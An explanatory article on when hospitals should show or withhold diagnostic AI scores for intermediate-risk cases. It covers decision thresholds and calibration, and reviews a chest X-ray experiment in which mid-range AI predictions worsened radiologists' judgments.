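# When to withhold AI from intermediate-risk diagnoses: evidence on human oversight of clinical AI by level of risk

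## What "intermediate risk" means and how AI enters a diagnosis

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates how likely a disease is from a scan, a heart tracing or laboratory results. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Some of these tools draft reports or move urgent scans up the queue. Others mark abnormalities or estimate the chance of disease, and a hospital that buys one of those has to choose whether it decides a case alone, advises a clinician or is not used for that case. The best choice may differ between patients, and it is least obvious for those whose chance of disease is too high to dismiss but too low to act on at once.

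Suppose a woman of 63 who smoked heavily for thirty years has a chest CT scan for an unrelated reason, and it shows an 11-millimetre solid nodule in the upper part of her right lung. *Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in the United States find such nodules by chance in about 1.6 million patients a year, and that at least 95% of nodules are benign. Hers is more worrying than most. *Balancing Early Detection and Biopsy Risks in Sub-centimeter Lung Nodules* associates age, heavy smoking, a larger nodule and a position in the upper lobe with higher risk. Her doctor puts the chance of cancer at about 20%. A biopsy could injure her, and current methods detect only 70–90% of lung cancers. Waiting for a repeat scan avoids the risk of injury from a biopsy but gives a cancer time to grow.

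The hospital also runs an AI on its CT scans. One commercial product, from Optellum, scores nodules from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. Hers gets a 5. Should her doctor see that score before deciding?

### Four things that people confuse

Doctors and researchers use words like "intermediate", "uncertain" and "high-risk" loosely, for four separate things.

One is the patient's clinical risk, her chance of disease given the clinical facts. Lung specialists commonly monitor nodules with a cancer risk below 5% and send patients above 65% straight to surgery, as Gupta and colleagues describe. They usually order more tests when the risk is in between. The woman's risk is 20%, so she is an intermediate-risk patient.

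Her AI score, by contrast, is one program's output for one image. Her score of 5 is in the middle of the scale, but it is only one of ten bands of risk and does not mean she has a 50% chance of cancer. A middling score may reflect a borderline nodule, but a blurred scan or unusual anatomy could also produce one.

A clinician's own doubt is subjective, so one radiologist may be sure about a nodule that another is unsure about.

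Risk can also mean the stakes, or the harm that a wrong decision would do. The stakes can be very high even when a patient's chance of disease is small. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lung lesion. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for the lesion.

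The patient's risk, the doctor's uncertainty and the AI's score often fall at different levels. For example, a man of 40 who has never smoked and has a smooth 7-millimetre nodule is a low-risk patient, because nodules of 6 to 8 millimetres carry a 1–2% chance of malignancy. His doctor may feel no doubt at all, yet the AI could still give him a 5, which is in the middle range. A hospital policy that hides the AI's score for every intermediate-risk patient would let his doctor see the 5, but a policy that hides every middle-range score would not. If the 63-year-old woman had scored 10, the first policy would have hidden her score and the second would have shown it.

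A case can also be difficult when the AI's score is far from the middle range and the doctor is confident, if their assessments conflict. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Acting on either assessment could harm the patient.

### Counting errors, and checking the probabilities

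How much weight the score deserves depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose it reads the scans of 100 patients with nodules, 20 of whom have cancer, and the hospital counts every score above some cut-off as positive. The AI flags 18 of the 20 cancers, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it catches, is 90%. The two cancers it misses are false negatives. It clears 64 of the 80 patients without cancer, so its specificity is 80%. The other 16 are false positives. A lower cut-off would catch more cancers but produce more false positives.

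In this group 18 of the 34 flagged patients have cancer, so a positive result is right about half the time. Among 1,000 low-risk patients, 10 of whom have cancer, the same AI flags 9 of the 10 and 198 of the other 990, so only about 4% of the flagged patients have cancer. A doctor who reads a positive result without considering the patient's clinical risk will badly misjudge one of these groups.

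Because sensitivity and specificity change with the cut-off, researchers often report a summary figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 on data from 894 women. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would then have an estimated risk too low to justify cancer surgery.

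The division would destroy calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the disease is present. If a well-calibrated AI gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them have the disease. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on the records of 2 million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overstated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

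Calibration can fail when a model is used somewhere new. Software developed at a hospital where a disease is common may overstate the risk where the disease is rarer. Calibration can also fail when a model is too complex for its training data, which tends to make its risk estimates too extreme. This matters for any policy on intermediate risk, because some intermediate-risk cases will receive very low or very high estimates and look settled.

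### When to act: the threshold approach

The doctor still has to decide what to do with a probability, even a perfectly calibrated one. The standard approach, set out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), derives two cut-off probabilities from the risks and benefits of testing and treatment. A test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls between them. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower cut-off, the "testing" threshold, and should treat without further tests above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold. The 5% and 65% lines for lung nodules divide patients in the same way.

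The logic is easiest to follow with testing left out, so that the doctor either acts or does not. Write p for the probability of disease, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Acting is a mistake if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Holding back is a mistake if she is ill, and its expected cost is p times the cost of a false negative. Acting is the better choice when

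p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

The left side is the odds of disease. "Cost" covers money and any harm, including pain, anxiety and lost years of life. Here the stakes enter the decision separately from the probability of disease.

Surgeons can use ADNEX, for example, to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour. A common threshold for the extensive operation is a 10% probability of malignancy, or odds of 1 to 9. A surgeon who adopts that threshold accepts up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer, which amounts to judging a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless extensive operation. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

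New information changes decisions most easily when the estimated risk is near the threshold. A woman with an 8% chance of malignancy has odds of about 0.087, just under the 0.111 that the 10% threshold requires, so she gets the conservative operation. If she then has a test result that is twice as common in women with cancer as in women without it, her odds double, her probability rises to about 15%, and the decision changes. The same result would raise another woman's probability from 1% to 2%, leaving the decision unchanged. For a woman at 60%, a reassuring result would have to cut the odds more than thirteenfold to change the decision.

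A score in the middle of the AI's scale does not by itself make a case a close decision, because the threshold may be far from the middle. At a calibrated probability of 50%, the diagnosis is as uncertain as it can be, but a surgeon whose threshold for the extensive operation is 10% would clearly choose that operation.

Doctors have used the approach less than its logic might suggest, partly because someone has to put numbers on the harms. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, avoid this by reversing the rule. They start from the probability and ask how much worse one harm would have to be than the other to justify acting. For the woman with the lung nodule, at 20%, a biopsy makes sense if she and her doctor judge a missed cancer more than four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At 6%, the ratio would have to be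 about sixteen. People can often answer that question without putting a number on either harm.

Doctors must also estimate the probability of disease, and Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated it, both before and after test results. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a limit in the classic formula itself, which assumes that the probability of disease and the harm it does are independent. The formula counts the same thing twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, as with recurrent blood clots.

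*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions in the middle range made radiologists' judgments worse, although AI advice helped when the radiologists themselves were unsure. This is nearly the reverse of what the classical theory implies. In that theory, a doctor who weighs evidence correctly cannot expect to decide worse with more of it, and stands to gain most when the decision is close. If radiologists were ideally rational in this way, the paper concludes, the AI should handle alone the cases where it is confident, because a radiologist's time costs money, and the cases where it is unsure should go to a radiologist who sees its prediction. Given the experimental results, a policy based on uncertainty could help or harm depending on whether it refers to the AI's uncertainty or the radiologist's.

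### Ways to divide the work

Any one case can be handled in four basic ways. With AI alone, the software's answer is final and no clinician reads the scan. With a clinician alone, the AI plays no part, either because the hospital has none or because it withholds the AI's answer for that case, a practice the technical literature calls selective prediction. When a clinician has AI assistance, she sees its answer while she makes up her mind. When AI is a later check, she commits to a judgment first, then sees the AI's answer and decides whether to change hers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this last order, which lets researchers record what the clinician thought before the AI could influence her.

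Most approved tools support a clinician who makes the decision, but "clinician with AI" covers both people who mostly follow the software and people who often overrule it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positives while others accepted nearly all, and the overall rejection rate fell from 30% at the start to 12% by the second year. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so they can't show which radiologists were right.

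A hospital can also choose among these arrangements case by case, which researchers call delegation. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the physician Eric Topol favour a clearer separation of roles, and the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models. In case allocation, some scans go to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. For example, an AI might clear normal screening images and pass on only the abnormal ones. In the "AI-first" model, the AI gathers background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the "doctor-first" model, the radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up rather than checking the diagnosis.

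Risk-tiered oversight is a principle for choosing among such arrangements that gives humans more control as the risk increases. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) distinguishes a human "on the loop", who supervises a low-risk system and can step in, from a human "in the loop", whose oversight is part of the decision process, and a human "in command", who keeps ultimate authority even over high-risk or autonomous systems. The principle works only if these people can oversee the AI effectively. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that busy clinicians cannot reliably catch errors in complex software while also caring for patients.

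Risk tiers can be defined by the AI's confidence or by the stakes of the case. If a hospital sorts by confidence, the most confident cases are the first to go to the AI alone, even though sorting by stakes could send them to a person. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes an experimental system in which AI agents check one another's work and pass some cases up to a clinician. The agents were often highly confident when they requested human review, and most requests made with confidence above 0.90 involved cases the system had rated as high or critical risk.

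## The chest X-ray experiment: unsure AI predictions made radiologists worse

Withholding AI scores in the middle range makes sense for a hospital only if clinicians do worse with those scores than without them. The main evidence that they sometimes do comes from a chest X-ray experiment that Agarwal and colleagues first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026. One of the four authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, favours separate roles for AI and radiologists.

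### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford, so their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. In the four experimental conditions, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's prediction, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the prediction and the history.

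A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. An opaque patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. The AI, CheXpert, had no access to patients' histories. It was a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and it gave the radiologists only a probability for each possible finding. Before the experiment, the radiologists read about its accuracy and studied fifty sample X-rays with its predictions.

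The main results concern two broad findings. Airspace opacity means that part of the lung that should hold air appears to be filled with something else, such as fluid, pus or blood. A cardiomediastinal abnormality affects the heart or the structures around it in the middle of the chest. For each finding, radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

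Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist work both with and without the AI, in three versions of the experiment. Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups with and without AI would have required a very large and expensive sample.

| Version | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient once | 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 in each condition | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without AI |
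| Repeated sessions | 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | She might remember a patient |
| AI on the second reading | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look may differ for reasons unrelated to the AI |

The researchers also needed a correct answer for every patient, but they could not get one from medical records. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only through imaging, surgery or an autopsy. When a decisive test exists, doctors tend to order it for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. The researchers therefore based their diagnostic standard on the judgments of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. All five read all 324 cases with the clinical history and gave a probability for each finding. The researchers counted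 a finding as present if the average of the five probabilities was more than 50%.

The main measure of performance was deviation, the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer. If a radiologist put the chance of an opacity at 30%, her deviation was 0.30 when the panel's answer was "absent" and 0.70 when it was "present". The average deviation was 0.22.

### A zero average that hides gains and losses

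Judged by the panel's standard, the AI alone ranked the patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) of 0.85. Most of those radiologists would have come closer to the panel by copying the AI. Statistically combining the AI's score with the radiologist's own probability raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked.

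When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but they came no closer to the panel. Their average deviation from the panel was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and seeing the AI's prediction increased it by 0.003, which is well within the margin of error. They also took about 4% longer per patient with the prediction. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the deviation by 4.0%.

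Radiologists moved towards the predictions of an AI that was usually better than they were, but they gained nothing overall because the AI helped on some X-rays and did roughly as much harm on others. Agarwal and colleagues divided the cases into five equal bands by AI score. When the score was below 0.2, a confident prediction that the finding was absent, radiologists who saw it came closer to the panel. When it was between 0.2 and 0.6, they moved further from the panel and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. They seemed to improve again between 0.6 and 0.8, although there were too few cases to be sure.

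The researchers attribute the harm mainly to radiologists treating the AI's score as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

"Middle" here refers to the AI's score for one finding on one image. The experiment did not sort patients by clinical risk, so it does not directly show whether AI would help or harm the doctor of an intermediate-risk patient such as the 63-year-old woman with the lung nodule. It is relevant to her case only because her score was 5 out of 10.

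### When the radiologist is the one who is unsure

In two versions of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues could also sort cases by the probability she gave without it. The AI helped when that probability was in the middle and did harm when she was confident that the finding was absent.

The two ways of sorting cases lead to different policies. If the hospital sorts by the AI's score, it should withhold predictions the AI is unsure about. If it sorts by the radiologist's own probability, it should show the AI's prediction to radiologists who are unsure and withhold it from those who are confident that there is no abnormality.

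If a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 50% and the AI's score is 0.4, the first policy would hide the score and the second would show it. If she puts the chance at 5% and the AI's score is 0.1, the first policy would show the score and the second would hide it. The separate averages can't show which policy is better in either case, because each band of AI scores mixes confident and unsure radiologists, and each band of radiologists' probabilities mixes high and low AI scores.

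A policy based on the AI's score is much easier to run. Software can apply it before anyone opens the scan, whereas a policy based on the radiologist's doubt requires her to record an opinion first.

The evidence from sorting cases by the AI's score is also cleaner, because that score is fixed for each image, while a radiologist's probability varies from one reading to the next. Suppose a radiologist says 50% about an image to which she would usually give 20%, and the panel's answer is "absent". Her deviation is 0.50, but on another reading it would probably be nearer 0.20, whether or not she saw an AI score. If she says 5% instead, another reading would probably make her look worse. This variation could explain some of the benefit to unsure radiologists and some of the harm to confident ones. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) deals with a similar problem in measuring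 which radiologists gain from AI by judging each radiologist's skill on other patients.

### Sending each case to the AI or to a radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out how a hospital should divide the cases, given how these radiologists behaved. At each AI score, a case can go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The best choice is the one with the lowest total of

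(price of a missed diagnosis × expected loss from errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

The loss is measured in missed diagnoses, with a false alarm counting as about half a missed diagnosis. The researchers estimated this ratio from the participants' follow-up recommendations. A radiologist's reading costs $10 per patient, with or without AI, and the AI's prediction is free.

Nobody knows the right price for a missed diagnosis, so the researchers tried a wide range. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if the price is below $100. At $100, $10 readings by a radiologist have to prevent ten missed diagnoses per hundred patients to pay for themselves. Radiologists working alone made errors equivalent to only about 12.4 missed diagnoses per hundred patients, so there was little room for an improvement that large. At $10,000, the readings pay for themselves if they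 prevent one missed diagnosis per thousand patients.

As the price rises, radiologists take on more cases, up to 51%, and should read most of those without the AI's prediction. A hospital where unassisted radiologists read every case would also save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient by switching to the policy with the fewest costly errors.

Few cases go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, because another option is usually better. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction improved the radiologists' judgments, but the AI alone did better still. When its score was in the middle range, radiologists did better without it. A missed pneumonia or lung cancer surely costs far more than $100, so the results that matter most for a hospital are those that put a high price on a missed diagnosis, and those leave a large role for radiologists. The policy depends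 on both the stakes, which the price reflects, and the probability of disease, which the AI score reflects.

The argument for withholding also depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction would take nearly four in five cases at a price of $10,000. The argument is therefore partly one for better training, though this experiment did not test whether training works.

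The analysis also treats each finding separately, but in practice a radiologist reports on a whole X-ray. If the AI's score is 0.05 for a heart abnormality and 0.4 for an opacity, the policy could assign the heart to the AI and the lungs to a radiologist.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used public data from the same experiment and got a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They trained software to choose who should decide each case. When it could choose among the AI, a radiologist and a radiologist with AI assistance, its decisions were 97.5% accurate, and it sent about 38% of cases to a person. When they removed the option of a radiologist with AI assistance, accuracy was 92.0%, the same as for the AI alone.

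The conflict is smaller than it looks. Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists who read each image into a single reader, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Their best software needed only the name of the finding in question, not the X-ray or the AI's score, so it had learned something like "use an assisted radiologist for fractures" rather than how to recognise doubtful patients. Raw accuracy is also a weak measure here. Across the specific findings for which the AI made predictions, the Mount Sinai panel judged only about 4% present, so a reader who always answered "absent" would agree with the panel about 96% of the time. The study is a reason to doubt that assistance is rarely worthwhile for every kind of finding, but it offers little evidence on whether a radiologist should see a middle-range score.

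### Which radiologists gain from AI

AI could also help some radiologists and hurt others while having an average effect of zero. In the main experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with AI on the two main findings. A hospital that could identify them in advance might show AI predictions only to them.

The same research group looked for ways to do this in an analysis of 140 of the radiologists, published in 2024. Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Poor performance without AI was not a reliable predictor either. The quality of the AI's prediction did matter. Radiologists did worse when the AI made large errors, which suggests that they could not tell good predictions from bad ones. Some radiologists "are helped while others are hurt by it", Rajpurkar said in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help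 or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, and he argued for tailoring AI assistance to the individual.

Martin found a partial answer by including all 227 radiologists and adding a measure of the gap between each one's average confidence and her accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 88% of the time has a gap of seven points. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than others who were about equally accurate, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar gaps. This makes sense because a weaker radiologist has more to learn from the AI but also has to know when she needs it.

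The differences are modest. A radiologist one standard deviation better at judging her own accuracy gained about half a percentage point more, and one who was one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more. Neither association was statistically significant when Martin repeated the analysis on a list of 140 radiologists that came with the earlier study's code. He also found that accuracy across 15 findings was slightly higher with AI, at 90.6% compared with 90.1%. This measure differs from the one behind the zero average because it covers more findings and scores each answer as right or wrong, but the result is still a reason not to treat "no improvement" as a precise zero.

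None of this is enough to sort radiologists by their CVs. A hospital would have to test its own staff with its own AI.

### How well the finding holds up

The most obvious worry is that the five experts on the panel can all be wrong, and that a different five might have judged some cases differently. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-ray readings by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, found that AI systems and humans disagreed overall about as often as humans disagreed with one another, although this varied widely between findings.

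The comparison between the AI and the radiologists depends heavily on the choice of standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the other participants' own readings, the share of radiologists the AI outperformed fell from 78% to 43% or 48%, depending on whether those readings used the clinical history. Under the original standard, the AI's rank also varied by finding, from the 42nd percentile for fluid in the lungs (edema) to the 89th for partial lung collapse (atelectasis). The claim that the AI beat most radiologists is therefore about these two broad findings, as judged against this panel.

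The average effect of showing the AI's prediction was more stable. Across the alternative standards, it ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019, compared with a typical deviation of about 0.2. The researchers report that under these standards, showing the prediction still broadly helped at low scores and did harm at middle scores.

One of those checks addresses the possibility that X-rays that were hard for the AI may also have divided the experts, so a radiologist could look worse merely for disagreeing with a narrow majority. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows how much disputed labels can affect a comparison. For atelectasis, human readers were 31 percentage points more accurate than an AI where the experts all agreed on the label, but only 8 points more accurate where 60% of them agreed. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis on the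 cases where the panel's average was clearly different from 50%, roughly 70% of the data, and still found the harm in the middle range.

The researchers also tested whether the radiologists were careless or remembered earlier answers. A chance to win $120 for accuracy made no significant difference. In the version with repeated sessions, seeing an AI prediction in an earlier session did not move a radiologist's later answers closer to it. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

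Too few patients had scores above 0.8 for the experiment to show what happens when the AI is confident that disease is present. A policy of showing radiologists all confident predictions and hiding the rest therefore has support only when the AI is confident that a finding is absent, and the analysis would leave radiologists out of those cases altogether.

Poor calibration of the AI may also have contributed to the harm. In the largest version of the experiment, its scores averaged about 0.31, roughly twice the 15% of cases in which the panel judged a finding present. A score of 0.4 may therefore have corresponded to a much lower risk, and radiologists who took it literally would have raised their estimates when they should have lowered them. The researchers got similar results when they recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities, but that does not correct the AI scores the radiologists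 saw. If inflated scores caused some of the harm, a hospital could recalibrate them before deciding to hide them.

Participants also used an unfamiliar tool for at most a few sessions and never learned how their patients fared, while radiologists in hospitals have years to adjust. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, radiologists overruled the AI less and less over two years. The monthly number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled during the study, with no change in patient mortality. Their study can't show whether the radiologists were learning to use the AI well or merely to accept it, but it does show that behaviour in the first few weeks is a poor predictor of later behaviour.

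### Whether a stronger AI would change the result

CheXpert was seven years old by the 2026 revision, and it worked from small images of 320 by 320 pixels. A better system would probably give fewer middle-range scores, and following it blindly would do less damage. But Agarwal and colleagues describe a problem in how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own, which a more accurate AI would not fix by itself.

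*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a much stronger AI in a neighbouring field. In a randomised crossover trial, pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Assistance raised their accuracy by between 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points, a clear benefit that the X-ray experiment did not find. But they were still less accurate than the AI alone. In the set of cases where the AI did worst, it was 93.8% accurate, while the pathologists scored 77.0% alone and 87.0% with its help. These results combine cases regardless of how sure the AI was, so they do not show whether the pathologists did worse when it was unsure.

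Newer chest X-ray systems give radiologists more than a number, and Agarwal and colleagues say their own conclusions may not apply to generative AI. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) tested a system that writes out its reasoning and drafts a report. Radiologists needed about 2.5 minutes for an abnormal case with its help, compared with 5.5 minutes without. The delegation analysis assumed that AI saves no time, because CheXpert saved none. A saving this large would make assisted reading more attractive. The radiologists also became more confident when the AI confirmed what they already thought. If the AI drew its conclusion from the same image, some of that confidence may be unwarranted.

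## Why a useful prediction can lead to a worse judgment

A doctor who weighs evidence correctly will not do worse on average when given more of it, because she can ignore what doesn't help. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did worse on average with the AI's score when it was between 0.2 and 0.6, so they either combined the evidence wrongly or misunderstood what the scores meant.

### A formula for combining two opinions

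Agarwal and colleagues describe the possible mistakes with a formula that uses the logarithm of the odds of disease. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which gives log odds of about −2.2. An even chance has log odds of 0. The advantage of logarithms is that new evidence can simply be added. Someone who reasons correctly would calculate

log odds after seeing the AI's score = log-likelihood ratio of the score + own log odds

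The likelihood ratio compares how often the AI gives that score to patients with the disease and to patients without it. Its logarithm is positive if the score is evidence for disease and negative if it is evidence against. To allow for mistakes, the researchers give each term a weight:

log odds after seeing the AI's score = b × log-likelihood ratio of the score + d × own log odds

Correct reasoning means that b and d are both 1. Automation bias means that b is greater than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too much weight relative to her own. Automation neglect means that b is less than d.

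She can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. She needs the ratio for patients whose X-rays look to her like this one, because it measures what the score adds to what she has already seen. If she uses the ratio for patients in general, she treats the score as independent evidence, even though she and the AI read the same X-ray. This error is called signal dependence neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why it matters whether a doctor and an AI make independent errors. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags her, her chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag her and their errors are unrelated, it is 83%. But if the AI always flags the same people as the doctor, the chance is still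 6.5%, because the AI's agreement adds no information.

### What the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues estimated b and d from the two versions of the experiment in which a radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI. To measure how much a score added to the radiologist's own judgment, they trained software to predict the expert panel's answer from the AI's scores and the radiologist's unassisted probabilities. They then compared three accounts of how radiologists treat a score. The last column of the table shows how badly each account fits the data, so lower is better.

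| How the radiologist treats the AI's score | b | d | Misfit (J-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of her own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for her own reading of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for her readings and the AI's scores on all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The account with independence fits far better, and statistical tests reject the other two in its favour. The radiologists seem to have made two mistakes. They treated the AI's score as separate evidence, and they gave it only about a quarter of its full weight.

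### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of an airspace opacity at 10%. The base rate is 15%, close to the average in the experiment. A well-calibrated AI gives a score of 40%. The radiologist recommends follow-up whenever her estimate is at least 15%.

If she treats the score as independent, she compares it with the base rate. The log odds are −0.405 for 40% and −1.735 for 15%, so the log-likelihood ratio is the difference, 1.33. This looks like fairly strong evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, her new log odds are

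0.26 × 1.33 + 0.88 × (−2.20) = −1.59

which is a probability of about 17%. She recommends follow-up.

Now suppose she had already noticed a faint hazy patch and decided that it was probably harmless, and that the AI was reacting to the same patch. Of 1,000 X-rays that look to her like this one, 100 show a real opacity. The AI gives a score of about 40% to 41 of those 100, and to 450 of the other 900. It tends to score the real opacities in this group higher than that. A score of 40% is therefore slight evidence against disease, with a log-likelihood ratio of −0.2. Of the 491 patients with that score, 41 have an opacity, or about 8%. The formula gives the same answer when b and d are both 1:

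−0.2 + (−2.20) = −2.40, or about 8%

The score contained useful information, and understanding it would have made the radiologist slightly more confident that nothing was wrong. Instead, the radiologist became less confident and ordered an unnecessary follow-up.

The result depends on both weights and on the threshold. If b were 0.26 but d were 1, her estimate would be 14%, just below the example's 15% threshold for follow-up. The participants' recommendations imply a much higher threshold, typically about one-third. At that threshold, her estimate would still get worse, but her decision would not change.

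### Why under-weighting the AI is not enough to cause harm

If the same radiologist gives the AI too little weight but understands that a score of 40% is slight evidence against disease, her estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough. With b at 0.26 and d at 1, it falls from 10% to 9.5%, when it should fall to 8%.

This is always true when d is 1 and b is between 0 and 1. Her new estimate then lies between her original estimate and the correct one, so if it crosses her threshold for follow-up, the correct estimate does too. She will sometimes keep a decision she should change, but a correct reasoner would also make any change she makes.

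She has no such protection when she over-weights a score. If the score justifies raising her estimate from 10% to 13%, but she gives it double its proper weight, she ends up at 17% and crosses the 15% threshold by mistake.

Someone who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's is not protected either, because she may be wrong about whether the score should raise or lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mistake can lead to a worse decision for any positive values of b and d, though a low b makes the error smaller. If the radiologist in the example had given both opinions full weight as independent evidence, she would have reached 30% instead of 17%.

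The guarantee for under-weighting holds exactly only when d is 1. If d were 0.88, a radiologist who started at 10% would move to nearly 13% after seeing a score that carried no information, because a d below 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%. But this does little to support under-weighting as the explanation for the harm, because d was almost exactly 1 in both accounts that allowed for shared evidence.

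### How strong the evidence for this explanation is

The most telling evidence is that radiologists, on average, raised their estimates after seeing an AI score between 0.2 and 0.6. Radiologists who reasoned correctly would have lowered their estimates, as would those whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight. Of the explanations that Agarwal and colleagues compared in this way, only one reproduces both the rise and the harm. In that explanation, radiologists give the AI too little weight and also ignore the overlap between its evidence and their own.

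The researchers also grouped the readings by how the independence assumption would shift the radiologist's judgment. In 22.5% of readings, it would shift her judgment in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the average distance from the panel's answer by 0.042. In 25.1%, the shift would be in the right direction but not too far, and the AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the shift would be in the right direction but possibly too far, and the AI increased the distance by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, these effects almost cancel out, which fits the average effect of about zero.

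Radiologists lowered their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This contradicts the simpler theory that they only revise upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis.

The explanation is incomplete, because the fitted formula gets the direction of all three effects right but makes them too small. It implies a fall of only 0.018, where the experiment found 0.095. The researchers also had not preregistered this part of the analysis. When they corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for poor calibration, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the automation neglect almost disappeared. The account with independence still fitted best, although all three accounts fitted much worse than before. The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap between their information and the AI's is therefore stronger than the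 evidence that they gave the AI too little weight.

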